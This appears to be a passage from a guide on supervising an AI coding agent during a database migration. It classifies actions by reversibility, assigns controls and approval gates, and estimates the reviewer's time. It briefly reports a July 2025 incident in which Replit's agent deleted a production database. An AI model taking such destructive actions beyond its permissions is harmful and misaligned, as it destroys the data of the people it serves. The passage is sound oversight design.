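| Class of action | Number | Examples | Control | What a person reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | 2,900 | Running queries, comparing record counts | A credential that can only read | A random sample |
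| Reversible | 2,000 | Editing scripts, filling a test copy | A sandbox with checkpoints | Progress, about every 49 actions |
| Compensable | 60 | Renting servers, changing shared settings | Idempotency keys, prepared compensating actions and a budget | The budget, at the start and whenever the agent reaches it |
| Irreversible | 40 | Deleting old tables, emailing customers | An approval gate tied to the exact action | The consequence, before it happens |

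The person first reviews the plan, including which systems the agent may change. The harness then enforces those limits by controlling which credentials the agent gets. In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted a production database, which Wang and colleagues attribute to a sandbox that allowed writes to live systems during development work. In this setup, the agent gets no credential for the live database until the test copy passes its checks.

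Because errors tend to start early, the first progress review comes after ten actions, and the interval grows to 49 actions if the work looks sound. Each review begins by automatically comparing the two databases on measures such as the number of customers and the sum of their balances. A reviewer reading scripts could easily miss that the agent has shifted every date by a few hours, but an automatic comparison of dates would reveal it. The agent copies records in batches that either finish or have no effect, so a late stop doesn't leave a batch half done.

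The agent can make some irreversible actions reversible before anyone has to approve them. Suppose 30 of the 40 are deletions of old tables. The agent can rename the tables instead and keep them for 30 days, which leaves one deletion to approve at the end. Nine of the other ten are batches of emails to customers, and the last is the switch to the new database. The company can reverse the switch during the first few minutes, but once customers have placed orders in the new system, going back could lose those orders. The person therefore treats the switch as irreversible and approves it separately.

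The company also tracks where data goes. The test copy contains real customer addresses, and the agent's error log includes the records that failed to convert. A request to send that log to the software vendor's support desk would look routine. In a consequence review, the person would see that the log contains customer addresses.

Halfway through, the agent discovers that the billing team runs a nightly program on the old tables. Renaming the tables would break that program. The approved plan didn't mention billing, so the agent has to return with a revised plan.

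The person's time might look like this:

| Review | Time |
|---|---|
| Plan and its revision | 30 minutes |
| 41 progress reviews at 1 minute | 41 minutes |
| Budget | 5 minutes |
| 11 irreversible actions at 5 minutes | 55 minutes |
| Sample of 60 unreviewed actions at 20 seconds | 20 minutes |
| **Total** | **About 2.5 hours** |

Approving all 5,000 actions at 16.3 seconds each would take almost 23 hours. The shorter schedule depends on classifying each action correctly, which the sample helps to test. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends sampling unflagged cases in this way to estimate how much the other controls miss. If the person finds no misclassified action among 60 chosen at random, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% are misclassified. That still allows for well over 100 mistakes in the whole run, so the sample can reveal badly defined classes but can't rule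 out that a deletion was misclassified.

The final deletion comes a month after the agent has finished. Before approving it, the person needs to know whether any program has read the renamed tables since the switch, and whether someone has restored the backup successfully.
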